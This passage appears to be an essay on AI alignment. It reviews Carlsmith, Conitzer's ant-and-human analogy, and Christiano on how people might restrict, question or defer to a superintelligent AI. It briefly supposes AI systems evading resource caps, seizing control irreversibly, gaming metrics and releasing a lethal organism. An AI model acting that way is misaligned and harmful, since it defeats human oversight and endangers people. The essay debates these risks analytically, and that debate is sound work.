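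An AI could also treat people well without sharing their values. In *Being nicer than Clippy* (Clippy is a hypothetical AI that makes paperclips), Carlsmith notes that the usual reasons for mistrusting an AI's values also apply to other humans, since few of us would trust a stranger to remake the universe as she thought best. He thinks being nice is different from agreeing about what is valuable.

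To illustrate this, he recalls an interview in which Yudkowsky asked Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer run by extremely slow aliens who practise something like factory farming. Fridman eventually agreed that he wouldn't simply slaughter them all to escape. An AI could be devoted to florn but refuse to take people's land and sunlight for it. People could then live beside it without deciding whether florn had any value.

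### Humans who serve ants

If people can't count on an AI's pursuit being harmless or good, they will want to direct the AI. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer doubts that people could give a superintelligence sensible directions even if it obeyed them, because it would have options no human could think of. No human can give an example of such an option, so he imagines that ants have somehow got humans to do what the ants want, as defined by the ants' own concepts, and writes these humans' memoirs.

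In the simplest arrangement, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters but never study anything, so when a disease kills the colonies, the humans do not know what to do. Other humans have more freedom to think for themselves, but they get their satisfaction from killing anteaters near ant colonies. They cover a large part of the land with anteater farms, release the animals beside the colonies and spear them, usually before they have eaten many ants. The ants would have been better off without humans. They could not have foreseen this, and nobody can explain it to them afterwards, because they have no concept of an anteater farm.

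Conitzer contrasts this with familiar stories about AI, such as the one about paperclips, where the reader can see the disaster coming. People might be unable to recognise an AI's equivalent of the anteater farm even while it was happening.

As a precaution, the ants could let humans study freely but permit only actions that ants would recognise. Under this rule, the humans identify a fungus that is killing the colonies and lead infected ants away. They could also develop an antifungal, but ants wouldn't recognise what they were doing, so the rule forbids it and many colonies collapse. The rule might not prevent abuse either. Ants can recognise when an ant is being led somewhere, so the humans could lead ants towards anteaters for the satisfaction of rescuing them.

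In the most ambitious arrangement, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. The Council cannot usefully ask the ants, so it interprets their behaviour, though its members disagree about how. They have decided that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that time would pass more slowly for them and they could see how other colonies develop.

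Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer, since ants that could understand these options would have to be very different from real ants. The Council might give up and maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain. But it would then be acting on its own view of what is good for ants, which isn't what people usually mean by aligning an AI with humans.

Alignment researchers may have a less extreme kind of AI in mind. Perhaps AI will go only a little beyond us, so that a very talented person could almost reach its level on one topic after a lifetime of study. People could then still contribute usefully to its decisions. Conitzer finds it implausible that humans, who appeared so recently, are already near the limit of what minds can do. He takes more seriously the idea that language and culture let us keep learning, but doubts that we could learn everything important. He points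 out that after a century, people still have little intuitive understanding of quantum physics. But engineers use quantum physics to design lasers and computer chips, so people can make good decisions about something without finding it intuitive.

He also considers AI that far surpasses humans only in some respects, such as engineering, or that imitates people without much understanding. Such systems could be extremely dangerous, but humans might still be able to direct them with the methods researchers are now developing. An AI could also be vastly more intelligent than we are and still have something to learn from us, because it doesn't know what it is like to be human. It would resemble an expert on colour who had spent her life in a black-and-white room and had never seen red.

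However intelligent an AI is, humans also differ from ants in that they can think there are things they will never understand, as Nagel's nine-year-olds can. Presumably no ant can think this. People can therefore ask an AI whether it is doing anything they would object to if they understood it, and tell it to wait if it isn't sure. The AI would still have to judge what people would object to, much as the Council does, but unlike the Council it could ask them questions and get useful answers.

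### Three policies and their costs

An AI can use resources for almost any aim, so people can restrict it by limiting its resources without knowing its aim. They could cap its computing and electricity, or try to make it apply a penalty to its own use of them. Even a very small penalty can stop a machine whose aim is finite. If the penalty for each check were a trillionth instead of a billionth, Minsky's machine would stop after 19 checks instead of nine. An aim like calculating pi is much harder to restrain this way. If every digit has the same value to the AI and carries the same penalty, the AI will never stop if the penalty is smaller than that value, and never start if it is larger.

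Capping an AI's resources means giving up whatever it could have done with more, including any cures it might have found and any value in its own pursuit. The cap also gives the AI a reason to evade it. And an AI can do great harm with few resources. In one of Conitzer's examples, an AI suddenly releases an organism that kills everyone, which might not take much computing or electricity. People would therefore have to limit the AI's effects as well, but they can list only effects they have concepts for.

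In another of the memoirs, the ants' most important concepts are sacred. The humans must not alter the Ant Hill but may otherwise do as they see fit. To protect the ants, they fill Mars with laboratories, spread through the galaxy and plan to steer the Earth to safety as the Sun ages. The ants are safe, but they can never live on another planet if that would require slightly different ant hills, even if they would have liked to.

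Limits may also be morally objectionable. The economist Robin Hanson accuses people who worry about AI of treating AIs as alien and seeking too much control over the values that will shape the future. Carlsmith finds some of this criticism implausible but thinks Hanson has identified a real discomfort.

People could instead permit an AI to do only what it can explain to them. In an interview, Christiano imagined an AI that proposes a particle accelerator design and justifies it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. People could approve the design and see what happened, or refuse it and permanently rule out a large range of things the AI could do. Refusing would leave them like the ants that can't have an antifungal. Doctors used aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it works, so a strict rule would have kept it from their patients until then.

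A less restrictive rule would require people to understand the result but not the method. Mathematicians already work this way when they use Lean to check a proof, and a clinical trial can show that a drug works without showing how. But a trial can miss effects that nobody thought to measure, just as a test that counted dead anteaters would give the humans with the anteater farms a high score.

An AI that could only answer questions would be unable to act directly, but people would benefit only from the answers they could understand. In Conitzer's ant analogy, the ants limit humans to answering questions. The humans learn to tell the ants where food and predators are, though this doesn't always save them. But the humans cannot explain infectious disease to the ants, so a fungus spreads among them.

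The remaining policy is to defer to the AI. Conitzer thinks people might be more comfortable with this if there are moral truths, because a superintelligence is more likely than we are to discover them. It might then act on them by inclination or because of how people trained it. But he asks what we would do if the right thing turned out to be letting humanity gradually die out and filling the universe with a society of lizards, which people who deferred completely would have to accept.

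Christiano calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control than accept a 10 percent chance of extinction and a 90 percent chance of an aligned AI. Suppose the future under an unaligned AI would be either as good as the future under an aligned one or no better than extinction. By Christiano's standard, people would need to be more than 90 percent sure of the good future before giving the AI control. They could not get that confidence from a pursuit they didn't understand, so they would need other evidence, such as how the AI treated weaker beings when it had nothing to gain by kindness.

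Deferring to an AI is also hard to reverse, because an AI that has taken control may never give it back, whereas people who restrict an AI can give it more freedom later. This is why Christiano would strongly prefer an aligned AI even to an unaligned one that was probably good. Waiting is risky too, because someone less careful may build a more dangerous system in the meantime.

Conitzer compares superintelligence alignment to an NP-complete problem, because solving alignment really well might require solving every problem in philosophy. When an NP-complete problem matters in practice, computer scientists look for methods that work reasonably well, even if no fast method always finds the best answer. Limiting an AI's resources and relaxing the limits as it earned people's trust would be an imperfect method of this kind, and people could start using it before they knew the AI's aims.
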